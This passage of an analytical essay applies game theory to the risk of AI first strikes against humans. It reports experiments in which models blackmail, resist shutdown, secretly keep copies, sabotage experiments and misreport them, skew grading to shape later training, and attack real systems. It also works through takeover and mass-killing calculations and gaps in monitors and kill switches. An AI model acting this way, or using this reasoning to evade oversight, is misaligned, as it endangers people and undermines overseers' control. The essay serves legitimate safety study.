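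Newer work refines these findings. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Schneider argues that the layout of the network also affects the risk of escalation. A command system that depends on a few central points is efficient but can give states an incentive to escalate deliberately, while a complex system, or one entangled with other systems, makes unintended escalation more likely. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which introduces a collection of articles, also warns that new technology can make leaders overconfident in a crisis, though it adds that some technologies may help keep the peace.

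### What states have that an AI may lack

State leaders have populations to lose. Players in the games often said that they wanted to avoid mass deaths, and one team called firing nuclear weapons "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first". An AI may care about nothing that people could destroy in return except itself and its plans. But a state can usually survive a first strike. Iraq lost a reactor in 1981 and spent the next decade trying again, which an AI with no surviving copies couldn't do.

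People within human governments also disagree with each other. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" by teammates for wanting to use nuclear weapons. Identical copies of an AI might not restrain each other in the same way.

Rival states know each other fairly well. By the time Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, they had watched each other's behaviour in crises for almost two decades, and they later agreed to inspections of each other's missiles. A new AI model has no such history and may be obsolete before it acquires one. People can talk to it whenever they like, but they have less reason to believe what it tells them than rival states have to believe each other.

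Developers can put the same model through the same crisis a thousand times, changing one detail at a time. No government has had this advantage over a rival. American officials, for example, could only guess how Khrushchev would have acted in Cuba with slightly different information.

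## How do today's models behave under threat of shutdown?

In experiments in 2025, Anthropic researchers put AI models in charge of email at a fictional company and gave them a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle was about to wipe the model and was having an affair. The model could accept the decision, argue against it, or threaten to expose the affair.

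Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's strongest model, chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to the company's post *Teaching Claude why*. Models from other developers misbehaved too. A follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), lists corporate espionage and murder among the other scenarios in which models did harm. In the murder scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. Many models cancelled it, though the researchers acknowledged that the scenario was very contrived.

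Some of the models' written reasoning closely follows the theory of instrumental convergence, treating survival as a means to the goal they had been given. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the research report behind Anthropic's post, quotes a model that called blackmail an ethical grey area but went ahead because "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability", meaning its ability to serve American interests.

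The emails made the wipe look almost certain, so q, the chance of a human strike, was close to 1. The model had very little to lose from a failed threat, because it faced deletion anyway. Almost any agent with a goal and no scruples would act in that position. The experiment is therefore mostly a test of scruples, and it gives little evidence of what a model would do if it put the chance of a strike at 20%.

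The 2025 study also varied the motive. Some models did harm when the company's new direction conflicted with their goal, even though nobody planned to replace them. Some did harm when they faced replacement by a model with the same goal. The harm almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat. A threat of replacement was therefore enough to provoke some models, but it wasn't necessary. It is odd that some models did harm even when their successor shared their goal, since an AI that cared only about its goal would lose little by handing it on. Those models may have valued their own survival, doubted the emails, or acted the way an AI in a story would.

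### Palisade's shutdown script

Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, used a simpler test the same year. It gave models a series of short problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered more problems anyway, which some models did by interfering with the script.

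The models were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and those that resisted may have given the first instruction priority. Palisade responded to this objection by making the shutdown instruction more explicit. Most models then complied far more often, but some still resisted at times.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether the tests show much about cases where the shutdown request and the reasons for it are both clear. The paper distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that some future systems will resist when their actions would lead to catastrophe. Palisade's tests bear directly only on the weaker claim.

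If unclear instructions do explain the results, telling the model plainly which instruction comes first might help a lot. Promising not to harm it would have no effect, because a model that interferes with a shutdown script to finish a list of problems isn't responding to its estimate of q.

### How training changed the results

The 2025 results no longer describe Anthropic's current models. *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored perfectly on the test, never resorting to blackmail.

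Kutasov and colleagues think the older models behaved so badly mainly because of a gap in their safety training. The training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with very little in which the model used tools and acted by itself, as it did in the email scenario. They suggest that, without relevant training, the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it by acting like an AI from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

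They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved afterwards, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
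| A larger set of those examples | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging because the training looked very little like the test. In the training conversations, people faced the dilemma and the AI only advised them. This training also used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of examples. But the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. In a separate experiment, training on documents about those principles and on stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

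After the advice training, a model in the email scenario considered blackmail, rejected it as a betrayal of its principles, and accepted the wipe as a legitimate company decision. Carlsmith calls this inhibition. An AI with enough of it would not attack even if it were certain that people would delete it, so such training could do more for stability than any reassurance about people's plans, if it works outside the laboratory.

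But Claude Sonnet 4.5 got its near-zero blackmail rate from training on situations much like the test. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had broader training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training too close to a test makes misalignment harder to detect but removes little of it. They also say their methods cannot rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action on its own.

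Even if a model isn't hiding its behavior during a test, a score of zero doesn't rule out a low rate of blackmail. A model that blackmails in 1% of cases would show no blackmail in 100 runs more than a third of the time.

### Hidden disobedience in newer models

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in 14 models in the summer of 2026. In one scenario, an operator told an agent to finish its work and shut down. The agent had instructions to comply gracefully, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began by copying its memory files to a public site, writing that it couldn't "risk being deleted". When the operator told it to remove the copy, it removed the visible one and secretly kept another. The files were a record of the agent's activities, not the model itself, so the copies wouldn't have let it keep running. Still, this is close to the behaviour in the theory, because the model faced shutdown,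 tried to survive it and lied to the person in charge.

Such concealment also occurred in a scenario where survival wasn't the motive. A research team wanted to alter an AI so that it could no longer report on its own inner states, and the model running the experiment had already objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. In one of those 11 runs, it made the experiment ineffective and then reported that it had succeeded. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly in one of 20 runs. Ten other models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, though they often stopped or changed the experiment openly.

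In a further test, Claude models tried to influence what later models would value. Lynch and colleagues asked them to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds to help with things like mass surveillance, so the correct answer was always no. In one version of the test, the Claude models learned that developers would use a "no" to train future models not to refuse. In the other version, they learned that developers would use a "yes" to discourage future models from following instructions.

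| Model acting as judge | Wrong when "no" would discourage refusals | Wrong when "yes" would count against obedience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 3% |

A stricter definition of following instructions cut Mythos Preview's error rate in the first version to 7%, partly because the model often declined to answer. Under the original definition, several Claude models still gave wrong answers up to 27% of the time, even when explicitly allowed to decline.

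The models here were protecting a refusal to do harm, which many people would applaud, but an AI with worse values could protect those values in the same way. The earlier argument that replacement threatens an AI's goals assumed that an AI might care what its successors want, and these models acted as if they did. They weren't trying to keep themselves running, and they could influence later models without attacking anyone.

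Lynch and colleagues found these cases by looking for misbehavior and adjusting the scenarios until it occurred. The percentages therefore apply to particular set-ups and can't be used to rank companies. The judging test used refusals that are especially relevant to Claude models, which may be why models from other developers gave far fewer wrong answers.

### When a model suspects a test

Laboratories have found that some models behave differently when they think they are being tested. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is checking its ethics, or worse if it thinks its victims are fictional. In a separate Anthropic experiment that Lynch and colleagues mention, researchers suppressed the internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised a test, and its blackmail rate in the 2025 scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

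In 12 of the 20 runs of the altered-AI scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs, compared with four of the other eight. This difference is too small to show that the suspicion had any effect, and a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Models' ability to recognise tests weakens every result in this section. A harmless model and a hostile one that recognised the test could both score zero, and a high score might come from a model playing along with an obvious fiction. Researchers can't simply correct for the error, because they often don't know its direction. As models get better at spotting artificial situations, low scores will be weaker evidence of safety unless the tests also become harder to recognise.

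### Models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London studied how models behave in the kind of confrontation that Schelling and Ellsberg wrote about. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, including one by each model against a copy of itself. On every turn, both players announced what they intended to do and privately chose what they would actually do. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

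The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 did so on 72–75% of turns and Gemini on half. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once a crisis turned nuclear, most of its moves were more aggressive than it had announced. An opponent that trusted Claude because of its record in minor disputes would have badly underestimated how aggressively it would act in a nuclear crisis.

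GPT-5.2 seemed to win more often and act more aggressively when a game had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games that had no explicit deadline and won six of the eight that did. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance of all six wins falling in the deadline games. Payne measured aggression on a scale up to 1,000, where anything from 450 up involved using nuclear weapons or threatening all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's typical peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In one game it showed restraint for most of 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th, just before time ran out. However, the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

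This resembles the preventive motive, because a model about to lose at the deadline had nothing to gain by waiting, much like an AI that expects its developers to replace it next month. The model's earlier restraint poorly predicted what it would do at the deadline.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. The other two wars, one of them in the same scenario, happened when accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to all-out war. With so few cases, this is only a hint that fear of being struck makes models more dangerous.

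No model ever made a concession, although eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minor gesture to complete surrender. Each model used smaller nuclear weapons in most of its games. In the war games run by Schneider and colleagues, only 9% of the human teams planned a nuclear attack, though their game had different rules and lasted two rounds. The models were also playing characters in a contest with a winner. They may have been imitating how leaders behave in thrillers, and nothing they did affected their own survival.

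### Attacks on real systems in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents from that year in which its models broke into other organisations' real systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model was told to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target machine and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the incident, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only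 when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 given the same evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

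Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue and that they had been reckless about harm. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, cooperation between models or attempts to conceal what they had done. Nothing in its pre-release tests had suggested misbehaviour this severe.

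The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Its report, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two security challenges. Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. The attack failed, and AISI (2026) says it caused no real-world harm.

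In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the incident in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked about it separately, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When they let it continue working, it attacked every time. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would do harm.

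The same team tested eight models in 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
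| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. Among OpenAI's models, the attack rate rose with each release, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported in September. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would against a real target. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm, so they might attack more often where the obstacles were smaller.

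These attacks weren't first strikes in the crisis-stability sense, because nobody had threatened to shut the models down, and q seems to have played no part in the models' reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues think the likely motive was to complete the assigned task, though they say this is difficult to establish. Reassuring a model with that motive that it won't be shut down would not prevent such an attack.

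The incidents suggest that an AI's sincere-sounding answers may be a poor guide to its actions in a crisis, even when it isn't plotting anything. Mythos 5 would tell a questioner that an attack was harmful and then carry it out. This inconsistency also casts doubt on the assumption that an AI has one stable set of values to put into Ellsberg's formula. Some of Anthropic's monitoring would have missed the attack on the software library, because the monitor accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated.

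People could also misread an AI's recklessness as hostility. The owner of a hacked system sees the same damage whether the AI was finishing an exercise or trying to escape. If a few such attacks convinced people that AIs were already fighting them, people might shut systems down on weaker evidence, which would raise q for an AI that did care about survival.

### Which links researchers have observed

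An AI that attacks out of fear has to do several things in turn, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Link in the argument | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| The AI sees its own shutdown as an obstacle to its goal | Seen in models' written reasoning in simulations |
| It harms people to prevent the shutdown | Seen in simulations, often in 2025 models and much less in newer Claude models |
| It hides its actions from the people in charge | Seen in simulations, mostly in one model |
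| It becomes more likely to attack as q rises | Tested only by comparing a threat with no threat |
| It chooses its moment according to its changing odds | Suggested by role-play with deadlines, but not seen when a model's own survival was at stake |
| It attacks real people because it expects them to strike | Not seen |

The fourth link is the central one for crisis stability, and researchers could study it with existing methods. They could tell a model that its chance of replacement is 10%, 30% or 90%, keep everything else the same, and count how often it does harm at each level. A sudden jump at some level would suggest a calculating player with a definite critical risk, while a steady rise would suggest something closer to Schelling's nervous householder. They could also vary how much the model has to lose, for example by promising to preserve it after it is replaced. The model might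 still recognise the test, but one that always did would have less reason to respond to the percentages.

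## Why might an AI's first strike kill people?

An AI could take power from people without killing them. Denmark surrendered within hours when Germany invaded it in April 1940, and very few Danes died. Salib and Goldstein count totalitarian surveillance as an attack by AIs, alongside biological warfare, cyberattacks and drone swarms, because any of these might stop people from interfering. F, the value of striking first, could be the same whether the attack killed nobody or billions.

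Whether an AI's attack is lethal depends largely on whether killing helps the AI. Killing people who could stop a takeover might make it more likely to succeed. It might also prevent a counterattack, or help an AI with only partial control keep that control. Ryan Greenblatt discusses these motives in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He adds that people could die later as a side effect of what a victorious AI built, or because it had learned goals in training that killing people would serve.

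Salib and Goldstein expect each side to make its attack "as damaging as the attacking party can manage" because they assume that a beaten opponent would regroup. But a lasting victory need not be destructive, and destruction can ruin resources that the winner wants. An attacker would therefore prefer the least destructive method that it trusted to defeat its opponent permanently. An AI with firm control of armies, power stations and chip factories might not need to kill anyone to stop people from regrouping, but an AI with less secure control might have to.

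### A war without agreed limits

Enemies often stop short of doing all the damage they can. During the Korean War, American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, but neither country invaded the other. Goldstein argues that people and AIs would find this kind of restraint much harder. He treats the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, with these payoffs (people's first):

| | AIs wage total war | AIs wage limited war |
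| --- | --- | --- |
| **People wage total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **People wage limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both hold back from total war. But if people think the AIs will wage total war with probability r, limited war is worth 0.4(1 − r) to people and total war is worth 0.1r + 0.3(1 − r). Limited war is better for people only if r is below 0.5, and the same is true for the AIs, given the probability they assign to people waging total war.

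Each side therefore needs some reason to expect restraint from the other. Schelling's answer was the focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that people choose it without discussion. For example, players who win a prize only if they all name the same positive number tend to say 1. In war, shorelines, borders and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons can also be focal points. Such limits often work because each side can answer a breach in kind. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the United States should aim at an enemy's forces and not its cities, which would give the enemy a strong reason to spare American cities.

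Goldstein points out that AIs may have nothing equivalent for people to spare. Any AI might be able to do military work, so there may be no AI civilians. There may also be no AI cities and no AI prisoners to exchange. A ban on biological weapons would protect only people, because germs don't harm software. And some data centres are inside human cities, so bombing them might kill many people.

His remedies would mostly make the two sides more alike. People could keep civilian and military AIs clearly separate, or give AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. They could also publish a "price list", an idea the physicist Leo Szilard proposed for nuclear powers in 1955. For each human city, it would name a cluster of computers that people would destroy if the AI destroyed that city. This would deter only an AI that cared about the cluster, and one with copies elsewhere might not.

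A lack of agreed limits removes one restraint on an AI that already has a motive to kill, but it doesn't create that motive. Goldstein's stag hunt is also hard to reconcile with the argument he makes with Salib. Limited war is worth 0.4 to each side only if some kind of settlement follows, and none can follow if the losers always regroup and attack again. Focal points would matter most in a smaller conflict that both sides expected to survive, such as a struggle over a few data centres.

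### Estimates of how many would die

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be a 25% chance of human extinction, and about 50% of people would die on average across all possible outcomes, which range from almost no deaths to extinction. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

He builds the estimate from separate causes:

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
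| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| An active wish to kill people, or to do something equivalent to them | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people in expectation | 5% |

An AI that had all the power and didn't care about people at all would probably kill them without meaning to, for example by overheating the planet with its factories. But Greenblatt thinks it could probably keep people alive by delaying its expansion less than a month and giving up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. So an AI with even a very slight wish to keep people alive might do so.

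He puts the chance that the AI has at least a slight wish to keep people alive at 85%. The wish might come from the AI's own values, or from the prospect of a reward from someone else who cared about people, possibly an alien civilisation. He sees a 20% chance that a slight wish would not be enough, because the AI was impatient, was racing other AIs, or never got around to it. That leaves a chance of 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%, that people survive the expansion because of this wish. He raises this a little to allow for AIs that care much more, or that don't want to expand quickly. He expects expansion to kill about 30% of people on average.

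The three chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 25 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about 50%.

On these figures, the takeover itself accounts for about two-fifths of the expected deaths. Most of the rest come after the AI has won, whether it attacked out of fear or ambition. Calming a frightened AI would prevent those deaths only if it didn't take over later anyway.

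The total depends heavily on the guess that an AI would care slightly about people. One reader who replied to Greenblatt put the chance of that at no more than 10–15%. With that figure in place of 85%, the same reasoning would make extinction very likely. A second reader, commenting on another copy of the *Notes*, argued that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. For example, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant caring enough to make a small sacrifice when the choice arose, as people often do. He thought even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

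Other critics expect either few deaths or no survivors. People would resist an AI that was making the planet uninhabitable, so it would have to defeat them completely or lose. Armies, hospitals and power grids also limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths can rise very quickly.

This seems plausible for a superintelligence that could finish any attack it started, but less convincing for a weaker AI, whose attack might do enormous harm and then stall. The Black Death, for example, stopped after killing perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, although no intelligent attacker was directing it.

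### Why a weaker AI might kill more

Greenblatt thinks a takeover by less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, because such AIs would be less confident of winning without mass killing. Extending the earlier example shows why. Suppose victory is worth 100 to an AI if it leaves people alive, but only 80 if it kills many of them and so loses useful workers and allies.

An AI might value a takeover without mass killing at 100, a takeover with it at 80, and failure at 0. A strong AI might have a 90% chance of taking over without mass killing and a 95% chance with it. These options are worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and 0.95 × 80 = 76, so it would rather not kill. A weaker AI might have a 10% chance without mass killing and a 30% chance with it. Its options are worth 10 and 24, so it would kill. With these values, an AI with more than an 80% chance of taking over without mass killing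 would never gain by mass killing, even if killing guaranteed success.

Suppose people make their institutions harder to seize, but do less to protect themselves from lethal attack. As before, coexistence is worth 60 to each AI, and being struck first or failing is worth 0. Suppose also that the AIs' estimates of q, the probability of a human strike, are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| | Before | After |
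| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success without mass killing | 50% | 15% |
| Chance of success with mass killing | 55% | 35% |
| Better method of attack for the AI | Without killing (worth 50) | With killing (worth 28) |
| Critical risk | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Share of AIs that attack | 83% | 47% |
| Share of AIs that take over | 42% | 16% |

The defences prevent nearly half of the attacks and more than half of the takeovers, but every attack that still happens is now lethal.

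Whether this saves lives depends on how many people a lethal attack kills and how many would die after a takeover. Suppose that 30% of those still alive would die after any takeover, in line with Greenblatt's figure for industrial expansion, and that the non-lethal attacks kill nobody. The stronger defences then reduce expected deaths if a lethal attack, whether it succeeds or fails, kills less than about 18% of people on average, and increase them if it kills more. This count leaves out the survivors' loss of control over their future, which is a strong reason to prevent takeovers even when the numbers of deaths are similar.

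The result also depends on the defences blocking the non-lethal method more than the lethal one. If people cut the lethal method's chance of success to 15% as well, it would be worth only 12 to the AI. The AI would then prefer the non-lethal method, worth 15, and its critical risk would rise to 0.75. It would also help if the AI disliked killing. If it disliked killing so much that a lethal victory was worth 30 instead of 80, the weaker AI's lethal option would be worth 9, slightly less than its non-lethal one.

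Failed attempts matter as well, because they can also kill people. Greenblatt notes that many rogue AIs make it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass deaths. He also thinks some measures could prevent such deaths even if they didn't stop an AI takeover in the long run.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

A RAND team set out in 2025 to test the idea that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team asked whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try.

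It concluded that causing human extinction would be very hard but not impossible. Even if an AI launched all of the world's nuclear warheads, of which there are more than 12,000, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team thought that engineered diseases or extreme, deliberate warming could in principle kill everyone, but none of its scenarios could happen by accident.

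According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as an aim, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, and got people to help it while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed.

An AI that attacks out of fear may not even meet the first condition. It attacks to stop people from shutting it down, which may require far less than killing them all. The study is therefore fairly reassuring about extinction during a first strike, but it hardly covers strikes that kill a billion people or take control without killing many. It is less reassuring about the aftermath, since an AI that controlled the world could take centuries to kill the survivors.

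### An AI that still needs people

For now, killing everyone would also destroy the AI. The research group AI Impacts points out that AI systems run on electricity from power plants that people operate, and on chips that last about five to seven years. Making new chips requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, and much of the knowledge involved exists only in workers' heads.

In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, defines a milestone at which this restraint would disappear. AIs would be self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every person died. They would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, build chip factories and repair one another. Cotra thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. But she thinks AIs could take over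 and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects a much longer wait. In a 2026 debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he put the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at under 10%, with a median estimate of 50 years. Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited mostly by their intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too, because they can't match human hands and would need constant repair. He cites a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

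Lee thinks that if the chip industry's workers vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart it, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on much of what those workers know by then, because automating the work is profitable, and that AIs may be able to work out the rest by experiment. She also suggests that a superintelligent AI might invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and use those instead of ordinary robots.

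The number of people an AI would need matters at least as much as the date. Cotra suggested that a mostly automated economy might get by with thousands of people, taking instructions from the AI through earpieces. Lee thought it would take far more, probably tens of millions, because so many small physical jobs are scattered around the world. But even 80 million people would be only about 1% of the world's population. So needing workers would give an AI a strong reason not to kill everyone, but a much weaker one not to kill most people.

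An AI that needs a few human workers has reason to spare many more people than those workers. Workers need food, medicine and transport, and most have families they would want to protect. Mass killing could wreck the economy that supports them, and survivors might sabotage the AI's machines. Greenblatt mentions a related restraint, that an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies during a transition. An AI trying to recruit engineers or officials would have a harder time after a massacre. But an AI that could control people by threatening them might kill some to frighten the rest.

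A weak AI has the most reason to spare people because it depends on them most, but it may also have the most to gain by killing them. The danger is greatest when an AI can manage without most people but can't yet control them by gentler means. If Lee is right about robots, AIs may become strong enough to take over without mass killing long before they can do without human labour. If Cotra is right, the two abilities could arrive close together, in either order.

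## When do human threats bring a strike forward?

People who fear an attack by an AI can threaten to shut it down at the first sign of trouble, replace it, delete it as a punishment, or destroy the machines and networks it runs on. Such threats can lower F, the AI's value of striking first, by making an attack more likely to fail. But they can also make waiting worse for the AI, by raising q, the probability of a human strike, or by lowering S, the AI's value of being struck first. A threat brings an attack forward when it lowers the value of waiting below F.

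### Shutdown at the first sign of trouble

The AI from the earlier examples values coexistence at 60, a takeover at 100, and both failure and being struck first at 0. It has a 30% chance of taking over if it attacks, and it puts q at 0.4. Waiting is worth 36 and attacking is worth 30, so it waits.

Now suppose people adopt a quick trigger, meaning that they shut the system down faster and on weaker evidence. An attack then has only a 20% chance of success, so F falls to 20 and the critical risk rises from 0.5 to 0.67. That change alone would make the AI more willing to wait. But people with a quick trigger also shut down quiet systems more often, which raises q to 0.7. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 60 = 18, less than the 20 from attacking, so the AI attacks.

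This result is close. The quick trigger added 30 points to q, but the AI would still have waited if the trigger had also cut the chance of success to 17%. With these values, taking 10 percentage points off the chance of success lowers the value of attacking by 10, while adding 10 points to q lowers the value of waiting by only 6. People can therefore add almost 17 points to q for every 10 they take off the chance of success without making an attack relatively more attractive.

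Companies are already building triggers of this kind. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the new system, described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Politicians want something similar. Rep. Lieu's office cited the same break-in in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

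Under OpenAI's rule, staff who can't decide within half an hour have to stop the agent. That is a very quick trigger, but a pause is much milder than a deletion. Suppose the trigger in the example only pauses the AI, and people delete it after half of the pauses. If the pause does the AI no harm, q is 0.35 instead of 0.7 and waiting is worth 39. The AI then waits, and an attack would still have only a 20% chance of success. An AI with something to hide would be less reassured, because it might expect an investigation during the pause to expose it.

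A fast response also lowers F only if somebody notices the attack. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. An AI that knew which attacks went unnoticed could ignore the trigger when estimating F, but it would still have to worry about false alarms.

An AI can't react to a trigger it doesn't know about, so a secret trigger would leave its estimates of F and q unchanged, and in the example it would still wait. Generous and colleagues want stronger secrecy for a related reason. They compare letting models learn from public plans for countering a malicious AI to giving an adversary one's war plans. But a secret trigger would not deter an AI already inclined to attack, and it would be hard to keep secret after people had used it a few times.

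### Why people would act on slight suspicion

It is tempting to answer that people should demand good evidence before they shut anything down. But that is usually not in their interest. Suppose peace is worth 100 to people, a needless shutdown costs them 2, and an attack leaves them with 0. Their critical risk is

(100 − 98) / (100 − 0) = 0.02

so a 2% suspicion justifies a shutdown. Schelling gives an equivalent rule in terms of odds. A side should strike when the odds of an attack exceed the cost of striking wrongly divided by the cost of waiting wrongly, which here is 2 to 98.

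The figure was about 8% in the earlier example, where people lost more by giving up the AI's services. It would be lower still for a model with a good substitute. A company that earned most of its revenue from one model might value the loss at far more than 2, and so ignore a warning that a government would act on.

A threshold of 2% leads people to shut down many harmless systems. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 AI systems are hostile, and a test flags 90% of the hostile systems and 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 hostile systems and 495 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the flagged systems are hostile. That is still well above 2%, so people who shut down every flagged system are acting sensibly, even though about 85% of those systems are harmless.

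Because of this, the AI can't bring q below a certain level by behaving well. If people run the test every month and its errors are independent, a harmless system has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. A misaligned AI with no plans to attack might face much the same odds. Its critical risk in the base example is 0.5, so false alarms alone would raise q most of the way to the level at which it would attack.

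A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If people pause each flagged system, test it again, and shut it down only if it fails both tests, about 77% of shutdowns are correct. A harmless system's chance of being shut down in each round falls from 5% to 0.25%, while a hostile system's chance falls only from 90% to 81%. A system that fails the first test but passes the second has a 1.9% chance of being hostile, which is just low enough for people to leave it running.

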